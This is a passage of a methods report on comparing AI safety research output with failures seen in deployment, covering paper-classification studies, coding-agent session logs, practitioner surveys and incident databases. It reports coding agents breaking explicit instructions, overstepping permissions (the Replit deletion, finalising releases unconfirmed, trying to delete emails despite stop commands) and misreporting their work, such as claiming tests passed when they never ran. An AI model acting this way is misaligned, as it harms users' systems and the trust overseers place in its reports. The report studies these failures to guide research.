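A paper on making an image classifier cope with noisy data would count as safety research for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, and "noise and outliers" was the largest of their eight types of risk. Roytburg and Miller would probably count it too, because their definition includes robustness. Silva and Oduro would put it in a separate class for reliability and explanation. Strauss and colleagues would include it in their sample only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "transformer" or "generative model".

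Silva and Oduro measured how much this matters using 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, but to only 27% of the 1,882 papers labelled as safety. They put 31% of those safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the remaining tenth under ethics. The two studies therefore counted largely different papers as safety, even though their totals, 2,874 and 2,182, are fairly close.

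Definitions also explain the most visible disagreement. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found "a vast array of concrete safety work" on the practical problems of current systems, while Strauss and colleagues concluded that researchers neglect real-world problems. Both can be right, because they used different standards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were arguing against the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction, so for them a method for coping with mislabelled training data is practical. Strauss and colleagues were looking for problems that arise once people use a product, and by that standard the same method is laboratory work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application, such as a particular use in medicine, which would have removed many of the papers Strauss and colleagues were looking for.

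The narrow definition is a poor choice for studying failures in deployment because it puts research on the reliability of deployed models in another class. Silva and Oduro chose it because it matches the risks that AI companies' safety frameworks cover. An analyst who wants to know whether anyone studies failures like the Replit deletion should start with a broad definition and label its parts separately, so that readers can include or exclude reliability research.

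### Who classifies the papers, and how to check them

The larger studies had too many abstracts to read by hand, as many as 100,000, so all three used language models, two of them after a keyword search. Keywords alone match too many irrelevant papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the 11,831 papers that matched, and it rejected nearly half.

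A language model can be wrong as well, so researchers compare its labels with those of a person or another model. The simplest comparison is the percentage of papers on which the two agree, but some agreement is luck. If two labellers each accept 77% of papers at random, they will both accept 59% and both reject 5%, and so agree on about 65% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

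κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Silva and Oduro labelled their papers with two versions of DeepSeek, then had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, relabel a sample. In the first step, which kept only papers on safety or ethics, the models agreed on 98% of papers, with a kappa of 0.89. In the second step, which removed papers where safety or ethics was a side note, they agreed on 85%, but kappa was just 0.46, conventionally considered moderate. This is a serious weakness because the second step cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

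Kappa is low partly because both models accepted most of the papers. DeepSeek accepted 77%, and Gemma accepted about 91%, judging by the published figures. At those rates, they would agree on about 72% of papers by chance. They actually agreed on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on how unevenly the labels are split, is 0.79.

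The same arithmetic implies that in nearly all the disagreements, Gemma kept a paper that DeepSeek rejected. One author reviewed 34 of these cases and agreed with DeepSeek in 29, so the stricter count is probably better, although a total a few hundred higher would be defensible. The models agreed much more on the broad subject of each paper (κ = 0.83), so the shares of safety research that go to each subject are more trustworthy than the total.

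The other studies give less reason to trust their classifications. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who each checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed on 111, which is exactly 92.5%. Kappa is lower than the raw percentage unless agreement is perfect or chance agreement is zero, so the reported figure is probably the raw percentage mislabeled as kappa. The real kappa would be lower, although agreement on 111 out of 120 is still good. Strauss and colleagues report no human check of their classification, and their article is inconsistent about which OpenAI model they used for it.

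### Papers, fractions of papers and citations

Many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions. If each institution gets full credit, one large collaboration counts many times over. Strauss and colleagues avoid this with fractional authorship:

institution's credit for a paper = authors from that institution ÷ all authors of the paper

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. An author who lists several employers counts towards only one. The method gives every author equal weight, so someone who ran a single test earns their employer as much credit as the person who led the project.

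In this case, the adjustment reduces the 1,178 safety papers to 693 papers' worth of work by the eleven institutions. The universities' count falls from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255, so the companies' share of the total rises only slightly, from 33% to 37%.

Counting citations instead of papers changes the results far more. The universities produced about 70% of the generative-AI research in the sample but received about 40% of the citations. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. When Strauss and colleagues count papers, only Google DeepMind still leads all six.

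Citation totals can also depend on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues mention that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. An earlier version is in the data under another title, with no citations. OpenAI's total for all its generative-AI research is 17,709, so including the paper would raise it by almost three quarters. Citations are a reasonable guide to which work other researchers build on, but a bad guide to relevance for practitioners, as the software engineering surveys showed. It's better to count papers when looking for a topic gap, using fractions if the comparison is between institutions.

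### Testing the 4% figure

In their best-known result, Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of corporate and 6% of academic papers address high-risk deployment subjects. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas: medicine, finance, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure, commerce, copyright and behavioural risks such as persuasion. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 corporate and 217 academic papers matched.

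The percentages are low partly because Strauss and colleagues divided by all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The 67 papers are 4% of that total. Many of the matching papers aren't about safety either. The share that is ranges from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright, and combining the figures for all eight areas gives roughly 114 papers, or about 16% of the 693 safety papers. This estimate is rough because some papers match more than one list, but it is much higher than the 4% calculated from the same data.

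The keyword lists are also narrow. The published list for medicine consists of "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and omits "patient", "diagnosis" and "medical". The copyright list has "copyright law" and "copyrighted material" but not "copyright". No list has terms for an agent that disobeys an instruction or deletes files, so a paper on what happened to Lemkin would probably not have counted as addressing a high-risk deployment subject.

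In other ways the lists are too broad. "Financial" matches a paper about training a model to read company accounts, and matches like this may explain why so few of the finance papers concern safety. Nobody has published a hand check of the matches, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 4%.

Keyword matching also identifies a paper's subject, not its evidence. A laboratory benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily, counts as a match, while an analysis of real chat logs that uses none of the listed words doesn't. The team's blog post, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), therefore overstates the result when it says that only 4% of generative-AI papers "address real-world deployment impacts". Strauss and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they had two AI models sort the papers on testing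 and evaluation. The models classified roughly 15–35% of those papers as dealing substantively with issues after deployment, with little difference between companies and universities. This check was quick and left many papers unclassified, but it doesn't support a figure as low as 4%.

Strauss and colleagues also concluded that companies increasingly concentrate on research into models before deployment. This conclusion depends partly on how they labelled the research, because they named one of their eight categories "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)" and counted every paper in it as pre-deployment research. The category includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But "reward-hacking" is also one of their keywords for high-risk deployment subjects, so the same paper could be used as evidence both that companies concentrate on pre-deployment research and that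 they neglect deployment subjects.

Comparisons between companies and universities are more reliable, because the same flawed lists apply to both. The universities published 2.3 times as many generative-AI papers as the companies, but nearly seven times as many that matched the misinformation list (53 university papers against 8) and about six times as many that matched the medical list (53 against 9). On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, the totals were nearly equal (28 against 24), so companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to it. Companies therefore seem to publish relatively little on some deployment problems and relatively more on others. Strauss and colleagues base their argument for outside access to company data on a stronger claim, that companies severely neglect the whole area.

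The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), reports the same totals but calls the 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability" research.

### What safety papers at conferences study

Silva and Oduro assigned each of their 2,182 safety papers to one main subject. Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) together made up 72%. These categories describe research methods rather than failures, and the totals combine years in which the field changed rapidly. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same period, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while research on attacking, testing and constraining models grew.

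Their figures on evidence are more useful, because they bear directly on the evidence gap. A paper could use several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

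Only 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17, drew on deployed systems. Silva and Oduro's definitions partly explain this low share. They describe ethics research as usually concerning systems that are "deployed or deployable today", and they put the reliability of deployed models in a class whose evidence they didn't record. They also read only titles and abstracts, which may not mention every source of data. However, even when the safety and ethics papers are combined, only about 3.4% drew on deployed systems. Evidence from deployment would be common only if a great many papers had been misclassified, so these figures are a fairly strong sign of an evidence gap in conference research.

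*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance using the titles of 28,560 papers from three machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. It estimated that there was roughly 8 to 12 times as much research on training-time methods as on deployment-time methods.

Silva and Oduro also found little research on the catastrophic risks prominent in public debate. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were mainly about control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is working against its developers), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. This result gives little support to the claim that safety researchers ignore today's failures because they are busy with catastrophe. The figure is low partly because each paper is counted under only one main subject. A red-teaming paper that tests for deception may count as red-teaming,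 and the 113 papers on scalable oversight are in another category, although many people work on oversight because they worry about losing control of AI.

Silva and Oduro gathered these numbers to argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness, racism directed specifically at Black people, goes unaddressed. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats a white, middle-class conception of "Man" as if it represented all of humanity. In their data, eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

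Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most research on social bias in the ethics class, so this result follows partly from the definitions. They therefore also recorded the vocabulary of every abstract, regardless of class, and found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. This is good evidence that conference research rarely treats racial harm as a safety problem. The counts can't establish why, and their explanation, which traces the safety movement's ideas back to eugenics, rests on other scholarship. The figures on subjects and evidence don't depend on the argument about race.

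### How separate safety and ethics are

Much of the evidence from deployed systems is in ethics papers, so an analyst who searches only for "safety" or "alignment" will miss it. Roytburg and Miller argue that the safety and ethics communities barely work together. They mapped co-authorship and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less impressive than they look. The abstract of the published version (2026) says that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the two fields, but the underlying results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few well-connected people hold most research networks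 together, so this result mainly describes how academics collaborate. The study also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

About half of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields, which also suggests considerable overlap in subject matter. The evidence supports a real social divide, but not complete separation. Co-authorship also can't show whether the two groups' aims conflict, as *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out. That paper divides alignment into task reliability, social judiciousness and avoiding an AI takeover, and argues that researchers need such distinctions before they can ask whether progress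 on one hinders progress on another.

### Research that never reaches a conference

Counts of conference papers leave out a lot of alignment research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say their review largely missed company research, preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Silva and Oduro left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers publish many of their tests for AI failures. Strauss and colleagues collected material from company websites but excluded system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model.

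These omissions probably affect some subjects more than others. The AI safety community developed largely outside universities, and a researcher who studies scheming may see no reason to wait months for a conference to accept a paper. Silva and Oduro's count of 28 papers therefore measures what conferences accepted and is a poor estimate of how many people work on catastrophic risks.

Unpublished company work is a bigger problem, because no search can find it. Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons. A developer could have fifty people studying failures in its products without adding to any of these counts. So the small share of published research on deployed systems could mean that few people do such research or that few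 publish it. Counting more papers won't show which is true, but asking companies how many staff work on each problem might.

Including more sources creates other problems. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't passed peer review, because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and because no search could cover them all. Removing duplicates by title doesn't fully prevent double counting, since authors change their titles. Forum posts are even harder to count consistently, because they can range from a passing thought to a year's work.

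Having people read a random sample of papers is a good alternative to a large automated count. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan for two people to code at least 30 alignment papers against fixed questions. In a pilot, Navaie alone coded ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This is weak evidence, partly because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own work, but the design is worth copying on a larger scale. If two people read 300 randomly chosen papers and 5% dealt with a particular failure, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

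## Recording which failures occur in deployment

Failures are harder to count than papers because most failures leave no public record. The main sources are logs of people using AI systems, surveys of the people who build or use them, and databases of incidents reported in the press. Their results differ widely. The most common failure in logs of coding agents is an agent breaking an explicit instruction, whereas in incident databases it is a person using AI to deceive or abuse someone.

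### Session logs

A session log records what a user typed to an AI system and what the system did in response. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, which some programmers publish with their code. The other 5,785 came from programmers who had agreed to log their sessions publicly through Entire.io. The agent worked inside a code editor in about three fifths of the sessions. In the rest, the programmer ran it from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

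Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the programmer visibly objected to it or corrected it, so the analyst did not have to guess what the programmer wanted. They call such failures misalignment, and include departures from what the programmer asked for and from what the programmer actually wanted, which is close to how this report defines alignment.

The researchers extracted the failures in two stages. First, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It wrote a record of each failure with supporting quotations, producing 29,896 records. The researchers read 100 of these and found that the model had sometimes flagged behaviour the programmer never complained about, or blamed the agent when the log lacked the files needed to tell whether it was at fault. So in the second stage, they had the model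 check every record against its quotations, which left 16,118 episodes (54%). Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine failures.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
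| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Made an error in a command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. In one episode with a broken constraint, a programmer wanted a minimal change that would let a database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Misreporting usually meant claiming success too early, for example saying that a deployment had worked when the programmer's next message showed that it hadn't. In 28% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, as in Lemkin's case.

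These percentages are shares of failures, so the 38.3% doesn't mean that agents break 38% of their instructions. Calculating that rate would also require counting the instructions they obeyed.

In most episodes, the programmer lost time and trust, but the system was not damaged. GPT-5.4, which also labelled the episodes, put 90.5% in that category. It classified 8.4% as causing easily reversed damage, such as a broken build, and 11 episodes (0.07%) as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent did something it had no permission to do, such as finalising a release without confirmation.

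The severity labels are the least reliable part of the study. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's label matched the experts' in only 64. If the model put about 90 of those 100 in the time-and-trust category, as it did overall, the experts put at most about 74 there. The 90.5% figure is therefore probably too high, although the experts may have judged many of the other episodes harmless or impossible to assess rather than worse. Serious damage was rare, with eleven cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900, but at that rate a million sessions would produce more than 500 cases.

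Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the programmer objected; in 5.5% the programmer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on people watching closely. That may well be true, but the 91.5% is weak evidence for it, because the study would usually have left out mistakes that the agent fixed before anybody complained.

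The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of episodes. The growth for broken constraints is statistically significant both in code editors and on the command line. The growth for misreporting isn't significant in either setting alone, so it may largely reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common. That increase may also explain the fall in the overall rate, because command-line sessions average 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in code editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than it rewards obedience or honest reporting.

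These figures include only failures that someone noticed. If an agent writes that all the tests pass when it never ran them, the session counts as misreporting if the programmer checks and complains, but looks like a success if the programmer believes the agent. The 22.6% for misreporting would therefore fall if false reports became more convincing.

Programmers also notice failures without mentioning them. They may fix a small bug by hand or press undo, and neither action appears in the chat. The chats probably omit more cases of faulty code than of broken constraints, because people are more likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects which failures people complain about.

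Tang and colleagues cite two findings from Baumann and colleagues' earlier analysis of sessions logged through Entire.io. Only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the programmers' final versions, which hints that programmers corrected a lot of it without telling the agent, although people also discard good code when they change their minds. Users pushed back in 41% of their turns, about eight times the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions. Part of the difference is that one episode can include several complaints, but the two teams must also have set very different thresholds for what to count, so a failure rate from logs is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

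Finally, people who publish their chat logs tend to be early adopters. The sample contains little from private company systems, where a deletion is likely to hurt customers. AI companies hold far larger logs and could apply the same method to them.

### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys can cover private systems whose logs nobody publishes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and 20 interview-based case studies, all conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results use only the 86 responses about agents that had reached a pilot or full production. Every question was optional, so some results use even fewer responses.

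The leading difficulty was "core technical performance", a survey option that combined reliability, robustness and scalability. It was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. A respondent whose agent ignored instructions and one whose servers couldn't handle the traffic might both have chosen it.

In the interviews, teams described errors that became more common as tasks got more complex, a lack of test sets that would catch those errors, and trouble fitting agents into older systems. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of mistakes only through later consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals. Some teams kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their agent's workflow. Public chat logs and news reports would be unlikely to contain either of these last two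 problems.

Teams dealt with unreliability mainly by giving agents less freedom. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows whose steps engineers had largely fixed in advance. Some teams let agents read data but not change it, or checked proposed changes in a sandbox first. Others gave the agent only its user's permissions.

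These restrictions are evidence of failures that no longer happen. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, so its users have no deletion to report, but the team loses all the useful work that the agent isn't allowed to do. Researchers who survey teams only about what went wrong will miss that loss. They should also ask what each team doesn't let its agent do, and why.

Pan and colleagues looked for successful deployments, so they heard little from teams that abandoned an agent because it was too unreliable. They also recruited survey respondents largely through events, an online course and their own professional networks. They present the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

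More recent surveys don't show a clear change. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, from late 2025, a third of respondents named quality as the main barrier to production, and quality was also the most common answer the year before. However, Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders, who named integration (46%), data quality (42%) and change management (39%) as challenges. People who oversee agent projects presumably meet different obstacles from the engineers who debug them. Both companies sell products for building agents, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

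In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described leading agents as unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts. But agents have improved rapidly since Pan and colleagues did their fieldwork. Teams may have relaxed the step limits since then, though only a new survey can show whether they have.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, whose use of AI tools was rising while their trust in the output fell. Their main frustration, mentioned by 66%, was output that was "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Journalists have no reason to report an almost-right function, and the programmer often fixes it, so this common failure is easy to miss in the other sources.

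### Incident databases

The best-known public collections of AI failures are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them and group those about the same event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that a small group of 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By mid-November its incident numbers had reached 1828, which is a rough guide to its size.

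The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated events. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in mid-2026, of which 9,218 were incidents. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

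The monitor is therefore about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but it doesn't contain ten times as many failures, because many of its hazards are just statements about AI. Of the nine entries dated 2 December 2026, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or advice from public figures or agencies, including Elon Musk's view that AI could lead to human extinction. An analyst studying failures in deployment should remove the hazards first. The AI Incident Database needs some filtering too. In Incident 1828, agents did try to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, but they did so while another firm was testing them, not in ordinary use.

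#### Duplicates and composite stories

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. Coverage of a lawsuit can go on for years. One of the entries dated 2 December 2026 is about Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which was major news in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues showed how much the total for a single year can depend on what an analyst counts. They searched for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, but they estimated that those entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nearly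 all of these came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

#### Press attention

A failure has to pass six stages before it enters a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each stage multiply. If a dramatic failure had a 90% chance at each stage and a mundane one had a 50% chance, the dramatic failure would enter the database 53% of the time and the mundane one 1.6% of the time. If the two were equally common in deployment, the database would contain about 34 dramatic cases for every mundane one.

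Trends over time are no easier to interpret, because three different quantities affect the count:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures recorded

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI use also grew enormously in those years, so these figures don't show whether AI became more or less dangerous per use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper based on the monitor's data, analyses the entries in 14 themes as media coverage, which is probably the safest way to use them.

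Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024, of which about 2.4 million got a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million did. The number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while the share of conversations with one fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. When the researchers accounted for uncertainty, the rate fell in 59% of their simulations and the trend was unclear in 32%. Even so, a few press reports probably couldn't have revealed either change.

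Editors' choices also affect the record. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers, at least 15 of which concerned AI-generated media in Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that election coverage had prompted him to search Kosovo's local press and work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Entries can also appear long after the event, and this batch included a wrongful arrest from 2021. Only 11 of the 148 were in the group for agents and cybersecurity. In one of these, which resembled the Replit case, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop.

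#### Silent fixes

If a company finds and fixes a failure before journalists hear of it, the failure never enters the databases, and few laws require the company to report it. If the company fixes it later, the entry may not record the fix. The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation's safety records but has no investigators of its own. In 2023 it began to tag formal responses from the companies responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found such responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. An analyst who counts entries may therefore recommend research on a problem that engineers have already solved.

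Missing technical detail also makes it difficult to identify causes. The database has fields for causes, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that these fields are optional and that contributors fill them in inconsistently. Automation can make the labels more consistent, but no model can recover a cause that the original article left out. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the database's reports, and its team has begun comparing eight models with expert reviewers (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026).

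#### Causes and harms of generative-AI incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful mapping of causes to harms. It covers the 499 incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. It excludes the OECD's monitor because the monitor is automated and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers coded every incident by hand, recording the harm, the people harmed and every failure mode that contributed.

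About 60% of the incidents (301) involved a problem with how people used the system. Of these, 198 involved malicious use and 80 involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating. Problems from development and testing contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 cases of hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. Design problems, mostly collecting data without consent, contributed to 112.

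The type of harm tended to vary with the cause. Malicious use led mainly to impersonation, political disinformation, sexual deepfakes and scams. When hallucination harmed someone's legal or civil rights, the incident nearly always involved false information presented in court. Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system at all. When the reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine, so their results are more reliable on the types of harm than on its severity.

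Li and colleagues found only three incidents in which the AI system's output was code, so few that they merged them with text, while Tang and colleagues found over 16,000 failures in coding sessions. Coding agents were much less common when Li and colleagues collected their incidents, but the main reason for the difference is surely that programmers don't report it to the press when an agent ignores an instruction. None of the 14 failure modes in the mapping is specifically about breaking an instruction, so the Replit deletion would also have been hard to classify. Someone who set research priorities from Li and colleagues' incidents alone would put deepfakes and fraud well ahead of agents that ignore instructions.

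### Combining the sources

| Failure | Session logs | Practitioner surveys | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction that the user corrects | Yes | Only as a general complaint | Almost never |
| False report that the user catches | Yes | Only as a general complaint | Rarely |
| False report that nobody catches | Only if someone checks the outcome | No | Only if it later causes public harm |
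| Small error that the user fixes by hand | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Failure that a team prevents by restricting the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Rare but severe loss of data | Only in very large samples | Only if a victim responds | Often, if the victim goes public |
| Deepfake or scam that harms someone else | Only in the AI provider's logs | Rarely | Yes |
| Slow harm spread over many people | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |

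The sources cover very different failures, so an analyst should start with one failure in one kind of deployment and use each source for the part of the answer it contains. Here is how that could work for Lemkin's problem.

1. Write a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating who or what is at risk, the situation that creates the risk, the event to count and the period. For example: among coding-agent sessions in which the user has forbidden changes, in how many does the agent make one, per quarter?
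2. Search the incident databases to find out how bad the failure can get. Read every match, merge duplicates, and set aside warnings, composite stories and tests. Use the date of the event and not the date of the entry. The resulting count is a minimum.
3. Use session logs to estimate how often the failure happens. Divide by the number of sessions in which it could have happened, which here means only those in which the user had forbidden changes. Check by hand every case that a model labels severe, because a random sample of 100 will contain almost none.
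4. Look for failures that nobody noticed. Take a random sample of sessions without complaints and compare the agent's statements with the files and test results. If 10 out of 200 such sessions contain an unnoticed failure, then 10,000 similar sessions contain about 500, with a plausible range of roughly 270 to 900.
5. Ask engineers what they stop their agents from doing, and ask users what they fix without comment. Report the groups separately.
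6. Present the results side by side. Adding them up would count some failures twice and mix single sessions with national scandals. If the plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100, follow Mengesha and colleagues and give no estimate.

Epidemiologists can estimate missing cases by comparing two independent lists. If each list contains 100 cases and they share 20, the total is probably about 100 × 100 ÷ 20, or 500. This method would underestimate the total for the two incident databases, because both depend on the press. A failure that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both, so the databases would overlap more than independent lists would.

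## Comparing research with failures on one scale

An analyst can't directly compare the number of papers with the number of failures, because most research categories describe methods rather than failures. To measure a gap, the analyst first has to translate one category scheme into the other or re-sort both papers and failures under a single scheme.

### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that translates the categories of one classification into those of another. Each row gives a category from the first classification, whatever matches it in the second, and the reason for the match.

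Categories often don't match one to one, which makes the comparison harder. For example, when an agent claims to have passed tests it never ran, Tang and colleagues label this inaccurate self-reporting. One of the classifications used by the AI Incident Database divides seven broad categories into 23 narrow ones. The false claim could fit at least three of the narrow ones: "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness", or a category for AI systems that act against human goals, whose definition mentions deception.

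An analyst can pick the best match, split the failure between all three, or count it in full under each. Any of these is defensible if the analyst states the rule and fixes it before seeing the totals, because someone who has already seen them can choose the match that produces the gap they expected. The table also needs a row for failures that match no research, since a search for neglected problems is supposed to find those.

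### Two ways to measure the difference

Once papers and failures share a set of categories, the simplest measure compares their shares in each one:

ratio = category's share of research ÷ category's share of failures

A ratio of 2 means that a category's share of research is twice its share of failures. Ratios show where a mismatch lies, but they are unstable in small categories. If a category holds 7% of research and 2% of failures, the ratio is 3.5, but because both percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.

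The dissimilarity index sums up the whole comparison in one number:

index = ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |research share − failure share|

The vertical bars mean that every difference counts as positive. An index of 0 means the shares are identical, and an index of 1 means research and failures have no category in common. An index of 0.25 means a quarter of the research would have to move to other categories to match the failures. The formula halves the sum because each paper that moves reduces both a surplus in one category and a shortage in another.

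The index works only if both sets of shares add up to 100%. The shares in Tang and colleagues' data add up to about 131% because their failure types overlap. Dividing each share by that total lowers the share for inaccurate self-reporting from 22.6% to 17.3%.

The index also depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories. Merging two categories can lower the index but never raise it, so a coarse classification tends to make research look better matched to failures than it is. Neither measure reflects the total amount of research. If every research team halved its output, all the ratios would stay the same.

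### Risk lists, model cards and incidents

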